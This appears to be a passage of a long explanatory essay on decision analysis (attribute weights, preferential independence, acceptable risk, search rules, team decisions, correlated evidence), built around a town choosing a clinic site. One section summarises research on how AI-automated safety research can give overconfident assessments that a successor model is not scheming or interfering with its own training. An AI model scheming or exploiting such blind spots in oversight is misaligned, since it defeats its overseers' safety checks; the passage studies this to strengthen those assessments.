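Fischer's explanation was that people take the range into account to the extent that the task makes them compare amounts of one good with amounts of another. Someone asked how important cost is can answer without thinking of any amount. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, found the same pattern. Direct ratio weights and weights from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare criteria in pairs, were both significantly less sensitive to range than swing weights and tradeoff weights. The experiment used a "bottom-up" version of the analytic hierarchy process, which might have been expected to make the weights more sensitive.

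Some of the older studies that Monat reviews found that people didn't adjust their weights to the range at all. In one from 1976, college students judged other students' performance from their mid-term and final exam grades, and the weights stayed the same when the researchers changed the spread of the grades. In 1991, Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. The sixth used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that the participants couldn't connect with anything they knew. This suggests that people asked about something familiar, such as rent or travel, already have a range in mind and answer for that range, whatever the experimenter tells them. If so, a councillor who says that cost matters more than time may well mean something definite. But the clerk doesn't know which range the councillor had in mind, and the next councillor may be thinking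 of a different one.

Unlike most decision analysts, Monat argues that if people insist on using fixed weights, analysts should fix the scales too. On what he calls a global scale, 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best values the decision maker has experienced or can imagine, not the worst and best on the current list. Adding a €10 million plot would then leave the other plots' scores unchanged.

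Monat supports this with a choice between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. When the scorer stretches the $200 spread over the whole scale, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets 7.0 points, against 4.1 for a Saturn and 3.0 for an Accord, although the Accord is the best of the three on everything but price. Full adjustment for range would reduce the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord would then win easily. Monat also calculates the weights for a buyer who adjusts only as much as Fischer's participants did under swing weighting. Price then has a weight of 0.507, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. So even when weights are elicited in the recommended way, enough of the error can remain for the buyer to pick the wrong car. However, Monat built the example to produce this result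 by giving a very heavy weight to nearly equal prices, and he accepts that weak adjustment makes little difference in many real decisions.

A global scale keeps the implied price of time constant, but that price can still be wrong. Someone's global scale could easily run from €4 million to €10 million, and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would still value 30 minutes at €4 million, whether or not anyone would pay that. Von Nitzsch and Weber also tested weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than weights elicited over other ranges. It seems safer to ask people about amounts, as Fischer's tradeoff method does, and to have them confirm the price their answers imply.

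### When one rate will do for every site

Even a rate in euros and minutes may depend on a third factor. The council might pay €1 million to save 30 minutes if the clinic has plenty of parking, but less if it has none. If so, nobody could settle the tradeoff between cost and time without knowing about the parking.

Decision analysts call the condition that rules this out preferential independence. Let *Y* be some of the attributes, say cost and time, and let *Z* be all the others. *Y* is preferentially independent of *Z* if

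(*y*′, *z*) ≿ (*y*″, *z*) implies (*y*′, *z*′) ≿ (*y*″, *z*′)

for every *y*′, *y*″, *z* and *z*′, where ≿ means "is at least as good as". In words, when two options differ only in cost and time, their order doesn't depend on what the other attributes happen to be, as long as both options share them. If every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

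A group of attributes is independent of the rest if preferences within the group don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with three or more attributes and some technical conditions, value is additive if every group is independent in this way. Each attribute can then be scored separately so that the sum of the scores always puts the options in the right order. W. M. Gorman made the condition easier to check in 1968 by showing that if two overlapping groups are each independent of the rest, their union is too, provided that every attribute matters. Five attributes form 30 groups, but testing four overlapping pairs that link all five is enough. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook made the test a routine part of decision analysis.

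Building the scores shows how the theorem works. Suppose a saving of €200,000, from €5 million to €4.8 million, counts as one unit of value, and the council says that cutting a 40-minute journey to 36 minutes would be exactly as good. Suppose it also says that a further cut from 36 minutes to 31 would be worth the same saving. A journey of 31 minutes is then worth two units more than one of 40. Repeating this gives a scale for time, and the same procedure gives one for parking spaces. Independence guarantees that a unit of time is worth the same whether the clinic has 20 spaces or 50, so the units can be added. The steps can differ in length, so the scores add up even if the council doesn't value every minute saved equally.

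At least three attributes are necessary because independence is too weak with only two. With just cost and time, it means only that a cheaper journey is better however long it takes, and that a shorter one is better whatever it costs. This doesn't limit how the rate between cost and time may vary, since there is no third attribute for the rate to be independent of. Two attributes therefore also need to meet the Thomsen condition. Roughly, if the council is indifferent to each of two exchanges of money for time, it must also be indifferent to the two combined.

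Technically, the council must be able to rank any two options, its rankings must not run in a circle, and each attribute must make a difference somewhere. No attribute may be infinitely more valuable than another, so enough small savings can always make up for a larger loss. The usual proofs also assume solvability, which means roughly that adjusting one attribute can exactly offset a change in another. Christophe Gonzales points out that requiring this of every attribute rules out those that come in separate steps, such as whether a site has a bus stop. One can't offset a small saving with a fraction of a bus stop. But *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that three solvable attributes are enough, or two if the Thomsen condition also holds. A sum that includes cost, time and floor area can therefore also include a yes-or-no attribute.

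The theorem concerns the order of options, not how much better one is than another. Swing weighting requires more than an order, because someone who says that one improvement matters half as much as another is comparing strengths of preference. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, point out that papers use preferential independence to justify additive values but don't state the assumptions they also make about strength of preference. Asking the council what cut in the journey would exactly make up for €200,000 avoids this problem, because the council only has to say when two options are equally good.

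### Late opening without an evening bus

Suppose the council is also considering whether to keep the clinic open until nine and whether to pay for an evening bus. Late opening is worth nothing to patients without cars if no bus runs, and an evening bus can't get them to a doctor if the clinic closes at five. With both the bus and late opening, they can see a doctor after work, which the council values at €90,000 a year.

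No pair of separate scores can represent this. Without a bus, late and early closing are equally good, so they must have the same score. But then they would also be equally good with a bus, and they aren't. The rate at which the council would trade money for opening hours also depends on the bus. It would pay up to €90,000 a year to keep the clinic open late with a bus, and nothing without one.

If late opening costs €40,000 a year and the bus costs €30,000, two people who assess them separately, each assuming nothing else will change, will both advise against the item they assessed. Together, the two would have been worth €20,000 more than they cost. As with the flood record and the memo about parcel numbers, both people are right about their own item, but here the problem comes from what the council wants, not from a missing fact.

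According to the British government's guide, a useful sign of trouble is that someone trying to score one criterion says "it depends on" another. The guide describes a different kind of dependence, in which performance on one criterion causes performance on another. Opening hours and buses needn't affect each other in that way. The health service can set the hours and the bus company the timetable without consulting each other, and the value of each will still depend on the other. Conversely, larger clinics cost more to build, but the council might trade floor area for money at the same rate whatever the clinic's size. "It depends" is a warning in either case, and the clerk has to ask whether the facts or the preferences depend on each other.

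The council can often repair the split by choosing different attributes. It could replace opening hours and buses with one attribute, the number of evenings a week on which a patient without a car can see a doctor. That attribute may well be independent of cost and parking, and one person can assess it after looking at both timetables. The council could also keep the two attributes and add a term to the formula that counts only when both are present. Whoever divides up the work has to notice the connection before making either change. Even when the attributes pass the test, a weighted sum may not give better decisions than an experienced person's overall impression.

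### Is there such a thing as an acceptable cost?

The town clerk asked the accountant whether €1.5 million was an acceptable price for the riverside site, and even a good rate for valuing patients' time doesn't settle that. Before the hydrologist's report, the price was acceptable because the extra €300,000 bought €400,000 worth of patients' time. If the owner of the hill site then cuts its price from €1.2 million to €1 million, the difference becomes €500,000 and the riverside price is no longer acceptable. It also stops being acceptable if someone offers an equally convenient plot for €1.3 million. Neither change affects the riverside site or the value of an hour.

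The best-known treatment of this problem is *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980). They argued that questions about acceptable risk are choices between options, and that people accept a risk only as part of the option they choose. Someone who drives to work accepts a certain chance of a crash along with the speed and convenience of driving, and might refuse the same chance if a safe train took no longer. Acceptable risk therefore depends on the available options and on people's values and beliefs, and Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no "single all-purpose number" could express it for a whole society.

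Fischhoff and colleagues sorted ways of making such decisions into professional judgment, formal analysis and bootstrapping, their term for using past decisions to guide new ones. Bootstrapping is an attempt to reuse a tradeoff. For example, a town that once built a library where the road floods six days a year might conclude that six days is acceptable for a clinic. But the town may have had no drier site for the library, and library visitors can postpone a trip more easily than patients can. Fischhoff and colleagues found that none of the three methods was always reliable, and that each tended to favour particular interests and solutions.

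Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, applied the argument to the idea of a *de minimis* risk, one so small that regulators can ignore it whatever its source. He objected that nobody should judge a risk apart from the benefits of the technology that creates it. Even a tiny risk is not worth taking if it brings no benefit, and patients often have good reasons to choose dangerous operations. He also held that the views of everyone who might be exposed should count, and a table of small numbers cannot include those views.

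A natural way to split the work is to have experts find the facts and elected councillors supply the values. Fischhoff and colleagues thought people should try this because it makes debates much clearer, but that a clean separation is often impossible. People's values influence which facts they look for and how they interpret them. Whoever defines the problem also has a lot of influence, because they decide which options and consequences anyone will consider. If the clerk lists only two sites, the accountant may correctly approve a price that would be absurd if a third site were on the list.

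Regulators can reasonably reply that an inspector can't reopen the whole decision at every site, and that a builder needs to know what the rules will allow before buying land. A fixed limit is predictable, anyone can check whether a site meets it, and a well-connected applicant finds it harder to argue around. The US National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) adds that officials who choose an explicit level of tolerable risk can explain their decision and the values behind it quite clearly. Fischhoff and colleagues partly agreed, recommending that laws give regulators clear and predictable mandates and that agencies build up dependable precedents.

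Suppose the county forbids clinics on any road that floods more than five days a year. A hydrologist can now rule out the low road, which floods six days, without knowing about the patients, the prices or the other sites. This is possible because the county has already made the tradeoff for all clinics at once, with some typical set of alternatives in mind. The limit will lead to bad decisions where the alternatives are unusual. It will block the riverside site even if the only other choice is a clinic that patients without cars can't reach. It will also allow a clinic on a road that floods four days a year when a €5,000 drain would keep it dry. The county accepts some of these mistakes in return for speed and consistency, which is reasonable when most cases are alike and individual judgments would be slow or easy to manipulate. But the limit is justified only by the comparison that produced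 it. If drains become much cheaper, the county should lower the limit, even though six days of flooding do as much harm as before.

In the US Clean Air Act, Congress decided in advance what a regulator may weigh. According to the National Academies, the Environmental Protection Agency must take the cost of technology into account when it considers new limits on vehicle exhaust, but may consider only harm to health or the environment when it decides whether to list a substance as a hazardous air pollutant. Officials can make the listing decision without knowing what it would cost to control the substance, because Congress has not asked them to judge whether the harm is acceptable.

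## Can "good enough" be set separately for each part?

The transport planner in the clinic example had to say whether a 40-minute bus journey was good enough. Nobody had given the planner a limit for journey time, so the planner could not simply compare two numbers.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gives the best-known account of how people find such a limit. Herbert Simon proposed that people take the first option they find whose result is satisfactory, which he named "satisficing" in 1956. A person's aspiration level separates satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones. Economists usually assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best, but Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate, for example, plays it without looking for another. When Simon tried this kind of search on two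 chess positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ legal lines of play in each.

### Where does the standard come from?

In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, although a persistent searcher may look for more options before lowering it. A planner who sees only one site can't learn from a search how high to set the level.

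Simon also worked out the best standard for someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller should accept any offer above the price they could expect to get by refusing it and choosing well from then on. Suppose the town has three weeks to sell its old library and gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anything from €200,000 to €300,000. In the third week it must accept the offer it gets, which is €250,000 on average, so in the second week it should accept anything above €250,000. The second offer has a 50% chance of being above that, and those offers average €275,000. Otherwise the town refuses and can expect €250,000 in the third week. It can therefore expect €262,500 if it refuses the first offer, so an offer of €255,000 is good enough in the second week but not in the first.

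An estate agent could carry out this plan knowing only the figure for the current week. Setting the figures is much harder because it requires what Simon called virtually complete information about the chances of later offers. He expected most sellers to start with a high figure, watch the offers and adjust it.

Simon allowed for a separate standard on each attribute, so that an option is satisfactory only if it meets all of them. Suppose the clerk asks for a site that costs at most €1.4 million and is at most 30 minutes away. Two people could each check one limit. They would reject the riverside site because it costs €1.5 million and the hill site because it is 40 minutes away. If no other site turns up, the clerk has to relax a limit. Relaxing the cost limit lets in the riverside site and relaxing the time limit lets in the hill site, so the clerk still faces the original tradeoff between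 money and time.

### Parts that must all work, and parts that can replace each other

Suppose the clinic can open on time only if all ten contractors finish on time, and each is 95% likely to do so. If their delays are independent, the clinic has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of opening on time. To raise that chance to 95%, each contractor would have to be about 99.5% likely to finish on time.

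Once it is open, the clinic needs a stand-in whenever its doctor is ill. Three people are on its list, each free 60% of the time. All three are busy 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so the clinic finds someone about 94% of the time. If the clinic wants to be covered 95% of the time, 60% availability is almost enough for each stand-in, although 95% reliability was too low for a contractor.

The reliability each part needs for the whole to succeed 95% of the time depends on how many parts there are and how they combine.

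| Number of independent parts | If all must work | If any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 25.9% |

A contractor who knows everything about wiring and nothing about the other nine jobs can't work out which figure applies. The requirement also gets stricter as the number of steps grows. Researchers have tried tasks of a million steps with language models. At an average of one error per million steps, such a task would have only a 37% chance of being completed without an error.

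The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has good grounds for every statement in a new book, but who has found mistakes in all of their earlier ones. The author therefore has good grounds for saying in the preface that this book contains a mistake. Each belief seems justified, but they can't all be true. The puzzle, now called the preface paradox, doesn't depend on numbers, but numbers make it less surprising. If an author is 90% sure of each of ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%.

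Whether 90% confidence in each claim is good enough depends on how readers use the claims. If ten town departments each rely on one claim, each runs a one-in-ten risk, which may be tolerable. If the clinic plan fails unless all ten are true, the same research is far from good enough. Someone who checks only the seventh claim can report 90% confidence in it, but can't tell whether that is enough to stop checking.

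### A search in which the standard does split

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a problem in which someone who knows only one part can set the exact standard for that part. A searcher has several closed boxes. Opening a box costs a known amount *c* and reveals a prize *X*. The searcher knows in advance how likely each value of *X* is, opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps the best prize found. A town that pays to survey several plots before choosing one faces much the same problem.

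Weitzman gives each box a reservation value *z*, which solves

*c* = E[ max(*X* − *z*, 0) ].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds *z*, counting zero whenever it doesn't. If the searcher already holds a prize worth *z*, opening the box will therefore break even on average.

Suppose plot A costs €10,000 to survey and is equally likely to be worth €100,000 or nothing. If the town already has a plot worth *z*, the survey has an even chance of improving on it by €100,000 − *z*. The expected gain is half that amount, which equals the €10,000 fee when *z* is €80,000. The survey is therefore worth paying for only if the best plot so far is worth less than €80,000.

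Weitzman's rule is to open the closed box with the highest *z*, and to stop once the best prize in hand exceeds the *z* of every closed box. Suppose plot B also costs €10,000 to survey and has a one-in-five chance of being worth €200,000, but is otherwise worthless. The rule puts B first because it has the higher *z*, €150,000, even though after paying for the survey the town gains less on average from B alone (€30,000) than from A alone (€40,000). Starting with B earns the town €62,000 on average, compared with €60,000 for starting with A. If B succeeds, the town can stop and save the fee for A, whereas B is still worth surveying after a success at A. In Weitzman's own example, a firm should first develop the technology that costs more, takes longer and has the lower average payoff, because it might pay off so well that the firm can skip the other.

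The surveyor of plot A needs only the fee and the odds for plot A to work out *z*, because the formula compares the plot with a guaranteed prize, not with the other plots. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, treat this comparison with an equivalent guaranteed option as a general principle for choosing under uncertainty. Weitzman explains that the other plots don't matter because the searcher could open any box later, so the only reason to open one now is the chance of a prize big enough to end the search. Poor outcomes therefore have no effect on *z*. If plot A were worth €30,000 in the bad case instead of nothing, its *z* would still be €80,000.

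The surveyor sends the clerk a number, just as the readers of the flood record and the memo should have sent the contents of those documents. A surveyor would need to know what the town had already found to answer yes or no to "is plot A worth surveying?" The clerk can answer that question for every plot by ranking the numbers.

### When prizes are correlated or must fit together

The rule requires that the prizes be independent, that the searcher keep only one, and that earlier finds stay available. The library sale fails the last condition because a refused buyer goes away, so its acceptance price depended on every offer still to come. The searcher must also be free to open as many boxes as seem worthwhile. If the town could afford only one survey, it should choose A, despite A's lower *z*. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, adds that both the order and the stopping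 point can change if the searcher may take a box without opening it.

Correlation is a bigger problem, because opening one box then changes the odds for others. Suppose exactly one of four plots is dry and worth €100,000, the rest are worth nothing, and each costs €10,000 to survey. A fifth plot is useless for building, but a €5,000 survey of it would show where an underground stream runs and so which of the four is dry. Its *z* is below zero because its own prize is always nothing, so a clerk who follows Weitzman's rule never surveys it. The clerk surveys the other four in turn, needs two and a half surveys on average and gains an average of €75,000. Surveying the useless plot first costs €15,000 in all, including the survey of the dry plot, and gains €85,000. The surveyor who put the fifth plot last was right about its value as a building site, but couldn't have known what it would reveal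 about the others.

Computer scientists have looked for rules that still do reasonably well when prizes are correlated. They mostly study a version in which the searcher minimises the fees plus the price finally paid, and they compare their rules with the best plan that fixes the order of the boxes in advance. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) showed that a form of Weitzman's rule still has a guarantee, which *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) gives as a total cost of at most 4.43 times the best plan's. The later paper lowers this to 4, and no fast method can guarantee a lower multiple unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. These are worst-case figures, and a real search may come much closer to the best plan. But in Weitzman's original version, where the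 searcher maximises the prize minus the fees, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result once prizes are correlated.

Scully and Terenin show that the rule remains optimal for a searcher who wants a fixed number of boxes whose values simply add up, such as three plots for three unrelated buildings. The rule may no longer be optimal when taking one prize rules out others. *The Price of Information in Combinatorial Optimization* (Singla, 2017) gives the example of kidney exchanges, where testing whether a donor and a patient are compatible costs money and each person can be in only one pair. A good match may use up a donor whom another patient needs more. Singla proves that a method based on separate values for each pair still achieves at least half of the best possible result. When prizes can overlap in more complicated ways, so that each adds less the more the searcher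 already has, Singla shows that no fast method can guarantee a good result, even if the searcher knows every prize in advance.

### Dividing up an allowance for failure

When all the parts of a system must work, engineers usually set the standard for each part by starting from how much failure the whole can tolerate. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin et al., 2017) describes how Google does this for its online services. Google aims to keep most of them available 99.99% of the time. Higher availability would cost a great deal, and users wouldn't notice it because their own laptops and home connections fail more often than the services do. Treynor and colleagues make an exception for pacemakers and antilock brakes. Because the target depends on the purpose, O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a guide to running such services, leaves it to the business to set. With a target of 99.99%,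 the remaining 0.01% is the error budget, the amount of failure the engineers are allowed.

In one worked example, a service may be down for 0.01% of the year, or 53 minutes. It relies on five other services, each allowed 0.001%, which together use up 26 minutes and leave 27 for the service's own faults. The engineers expect one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service. That is equivalent to 1.6 complete outages, so they have about 17 minutes to deal with each. They allow two minutes to detect the fault, five for someone to start work on it and ten to fix it. The person fixing it needs to know about the ten-minute limit but not about the other five services.

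Someone still has to see the whole system to divide the budget correctly. Two teams may both list the same database as a dependency, and Treynor and colleagues point out that it should count only once. Adding up the parts' downtime is safe even if their failures are not independent, because overlapping outages leave users without service for less time in total than separate ones. Estimates for backups, however, can be far too optimistic if failures are not independent. Three copies of some data, each available 99.9% of the time, would all be down together only one billionth of the time if their failures were independent, but Treynor and colleagues warn that they never are, since a single network fault can cut off several copies at once.

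Manufacturers divide up the allowed error in length in a similar way. If ten panels have to fit in a frame with 5 mm to spare, each panel can be up to 0.5 mm too wide. If the errors are independent and panels are too narrow as often as too wide, many of the errors will cancel out, so the designer can allow each panel an error of about 1.6 mm and rarely have a problem. A worker with a gauge can apply either limit, but can't tell from one panel which limit is right.

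Equal shares are simple but can be wasteful. Suppose the bus company agrees to use the low road as it is, and the council will accept ten days a year on which patients can't reach the riverside clinic. Floods close the road for six days and breakdowns stop the bus for five, which is one day too many. If the clerk allowed five days for each, the bus company would pass and the town would have to raise the road for €200,000. A spare bus would cut breakdowns to two days a year and might cost €4,000 a year, so the clerk would do better to allow six days for floods and four for breakdowns. The hydrologist and the bus company can then each check their own record against their own limit, though neither could have worked out what it should be.

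## How can correct answers to the parts give a wrong answer to the whole?

Once the clerk has set the right limits, the hydrologist and the bus company can each answer correctly, but the clerk can still turn their answers into a bad recommendation. This happens when two choices ought to change together, when several findings rest on the same assumption, or when the rule for combining the answers doesn't suit the question.

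### Choices that should change together

Suppose a few years after the clinic opens, both it and the town's hospital keep patient records in an old format, and each could switch to a new one. The table shows the yearly benefit to the town in tens of thousands of euros. If the formats differ, neither can read the other's files and the town gets no benefit.

| | Hospital keeps the old format | Hospital adopts the new format |
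|---|---|---|
| **Clinic keeps the old format** | 5 | 0 |
| **Clinic adopts the new format** | 0 | 10 |

The clinic's manager asks whether the clinic should switch. Switching alone would cut the benefit from 5 to 0, so the correct answer is no. The hospital's manager reaches the same answer for the same reason, and the town keeps getting 5 when it could have 10. The managers need a way to switch at the same time. More information wouldn't help, because each would still answer no with the whole table in front of them. The evening bus and the late opening hours had the same problem, since each was a waste of money without the other.

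Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, worked on the theory of teams, groups whose members all want the same result but act separately on different information. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, give the standard definitions. A member's policy *γ*ᵢ is a rule that gives an action for everything the member might observe, and *J*(*γ*) is the expected cost when the members follow the policies *γ*. A set of policies *γ*\* is team-optimal if

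*J*(*γ*\*) ≤ *J*(*γ*) for every possible *γ*.

It is person-by-person optimal if

*J*(*γ*\*) ≤ *J*(*γ*\*₋ᵢ, *β*) for every member *i* and every alternative policy *β*,

where *γ*\*₋ᵢ means that everyone else's policy stays the same. A team-optimal set is always person-by-person optimal too, but the reverse doesn't hold. Both formats in the table are person-by-person optimal if everyone uses them, and only the new one is team-optimal.

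Radner proved in 1962 that the two coincide under certain conditions. The main one is that the cost is convex and smooth in the members' actions. A convex cost has the shape of a bowl, with no second hollow for the team to get stuck in. Suppose the first bus arrives *x* minutes after eight and the clinic opens *y* minutes after eight. The drivers would prefer 8:00, the clinic's staff would prefer 8:30, and patients dislike a gap between the two, so let the cost be

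*x*² + (*y* − 30)² + (*x* − *y*)².

Given the clinic's opening time, the best arrival time is *x* = *y*/2. Given the bus's arrival time, the best opening time is *y* = (*x* + 30)/2. Only 8:10 and 8:20 satisfy both equations, and no other pair of times has a lower cost. The two managers could approach these times by taking turns. If they start from 8:00 and 8:30, the cost is 900. The bus company moves to 8:15, which lowers the cost to 450. The clinic then moves to 8:22½, which lowers it to 337.5, and further turns bring it towards the minimum of 300.

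The record formats fail the condition because there is nothing halfway between old and new. A convex cost can also trap a team if it has a kink. Suppose two crews each lay half of a drain, and the narrower half limits the flow. Every extra 10 cm of width costs each crew €10,000 and is worth €30,000 to the town if both halves have it. If both crews plan a width of 20 cm, neither should change its plan alone. Widening one half costs €10,000 and achieves nothing, while narrowing it saves €10,000 and loses €30,000. But if both crews went up to 30 cm, the town would gain €10,000 overall.

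Radner's result also requires a static team, in which nobody's action affects what anyone else finds out. The clinic team wasn't static. The accountant learned about the €200,000 for the road only because the hydrologist had asked the bus company about it. When a team isn't static, an action may be worth taking partly for what a colleague learns from it, which makes the problem much harder. The result still extends to such a team if costs are quadratic, relationships are linear, uncertainty is normally distributed, and everyone whose information depends on a colleague's action also has the information on which the colleague acted.

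Without special conditions like these, there may be no practical way to find the best set of policies. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows.

Person-by-person optimality also becomes a weaker test as the team grows. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, consider a team with infinitely many members and a cost averaged over all of them. One member's change of policy then has no effect on the average, so passing the test is very little evidence that the team's policies are optimal together. In an organisation of a thousand offices, each office may truthfully report that nothing it could do alone would make much difference.

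### How weak do the interactions have to be?

Herbert Simon used the example of a safe to show how much easier a problem is when its parts can be solved separately. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who can only test complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one, which takes about 500 tries on average.

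Few real problems split that cleanly. In 1962 Simon described an intermediate case, which he called near-decomposability. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to even out with each other. Over the first few hours, someone can predict the temperatures in one room while nearly ignoring the other rooms. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

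Simon made this precise with a table of heat flow rates between each pair of cubicles. The building is nearly decomposable if every rate between cubicles in different rooms is below some small number *ε*. How small *ε* must be depends on how accurate the approximation needs to be and how long it needs to hold. The town clerk can apply this by giving strongly connected questions to the same person and passing summaries between people. For example, the record format should be decided for the clinic and the hospital together, while the choice of floor tiles can stay with the clinic.

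Simon's result is about how a system changes over time, not how much a town loses by making its choices separately. That loss has a simple bound. Suppose the value of a plan is the sum of a separate value for each part, plus or minus interactions that total at most *r*. If each worker picks the option with the highest separate value, the town loses at most 2*r* compared with the best plan, because the chosen plan may be worth up to *r* less than the sum of its separate values, and the best plan up to *r* more.

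Small interactions can still add up. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and if each pair can raise or lower the total by €1,000, *r* is €45,000 and the loss could be as much as €90,000. That might not matter much for a building that costs €1.5 million, but it could easily change which of two nearly equal sites is better.

To test two choices for interaction, the clerk can compare the effect of changing both with the effects of changing each alone:

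*I* = *v*(both changed) − *v*(only the first changed) − *v*(only the second changed) + *v*(neither changed).

If *I* is zero, the two effects add up. For the record formats, *I* is 10 − 0 − 0 + 5 = 15, which is more than the benefit of the best option. For the evening bus and late opening, it is €90,000 a year, the same value the council gave for the combination. Calculating *I* requires a trial, or at least an estimate, of the joint change, and the number of possible trials grows quickly with the number of choices. Ten yes-or-no choices can be made in 1,024 ways. Testing only the 45 pairs would miss an improvement that appears only when three parts change together, so in practice someone has to guess which combinations are worth trying.

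### Ten findings that share an assumption

Facts can be connected even when choices aren't. Suppose the council thinks the ground at the riverside site is equally likely to be soft or firm. Ten laboratories test it, and each reports a result that is twice as likely if the ground is firm as if it is soft. By Bayes' rule, each result on its own doubles the odds that the ground is firm. If the results are independent given the true state of the ground, the clerk can multiply the ten factors, which raises the odds from even to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

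But if the ten laboratories all copied their figure from a single measurement, nine of the reports add nothing and the odds are 2 to 1. An intermediate case is probably more common. Suppose the laboratories did ten separate tests on samples from one box, and there is a 10% chance that the box has the wrong label and came from a firm site elsewhere. Firm ground always passes the test, and soft ground passes by luck four times in nine. If the riverside ground is soft, a single test still has a pass probability of

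0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5.

One pass therefore doubles the odds, just as each laboratory reports. The chance that soft ground leads to ten passes is

0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1003,

so all ten together multiply the odds by about 10.

| How the ten results are related | They multiply the odds by | Chance that the ground is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Separate tests on one box, with a 10% risk of a wrong label | About 10 | 91% |
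| Copies of one measurement | 2 | 67% |

More tests can't raise the factor above 10, because a wrong label would explain any number of passes. An eleventh test would therefore add almost nothing, whereas confirming the label would raise the factor from 10 to more than 3,000. A clerk who lists what each result depends on can see this, but a laboratory that looks only at its own result has no reason to think the label matters more than the test.

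Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply the same reasoning to AI safety in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. This research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

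Bowkis and colleagues argue that the overall assessment can be badly overconfident even if each piece of research is correct up to its stated uncertainty. They imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, the real probability is much higher.

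The researchers see reasons to expect such links. Copies of an agent share weights and training data, human reviewers tend to have the same biases, and papers reuse methods and concepts from other papers. The links can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

A group of papers can be dependent even when no two of its members are, so looking for links between pairs isn't enough. Bowkis and colleagues state this without an example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose three safety checks can go wrong in four equally likely ways.

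| Case | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong |

Each of the three checks is wrong half the time. Any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, while three independent checks would all be wrong only an eighth of the time. An analyst who compared the checks two at a time would find no connection and would estimate the risk that all three fail at half its true value.

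Bowkis and colleagues also think current ways of supervising AI by splitting up its work don't deal with this problem, which is separate from some subtasks' need for judgment. In AI debate, for example, a claim breaks down into the steps of a deductive argument, so if every step is true, the conclusion is too. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. They point to Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link each finding to what it depends on, with probabilities attached to the links. The soil tests would need a very simple one, with the label connected to all ten results. These diagrams leave out any link their author hasn't thought of.

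Using less evidence makes the map simpler, but reviewers must then be able to trust an agent to pick the few most important papers. Another suggestion is to have an agent produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of papers found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new work alone, and its success would be the score. Human reviewers would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, but the new work could preserve an error that all the original papers share.

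Bowkis and colleagues make a theoretical argument and don't measure how strongly errors in real research are correlated, so it is hard to say how overconfident an assessment would be. They acknowledge that correlated errors also affect human research, but expect the problem to be worse for AI agents because copies of one model have more in common than different people do.

### When the votes don't add up

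A clerk who doesn't want to rely on one worker might give each subtask to several people and take the majority answer. This can produce a set of answers that no sensible person would give. Lawyers call this problem the doctrinal paradox, which Kornhauser and Sager identified in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses one of Kornhauser and Sager's examples, in which a court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

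| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

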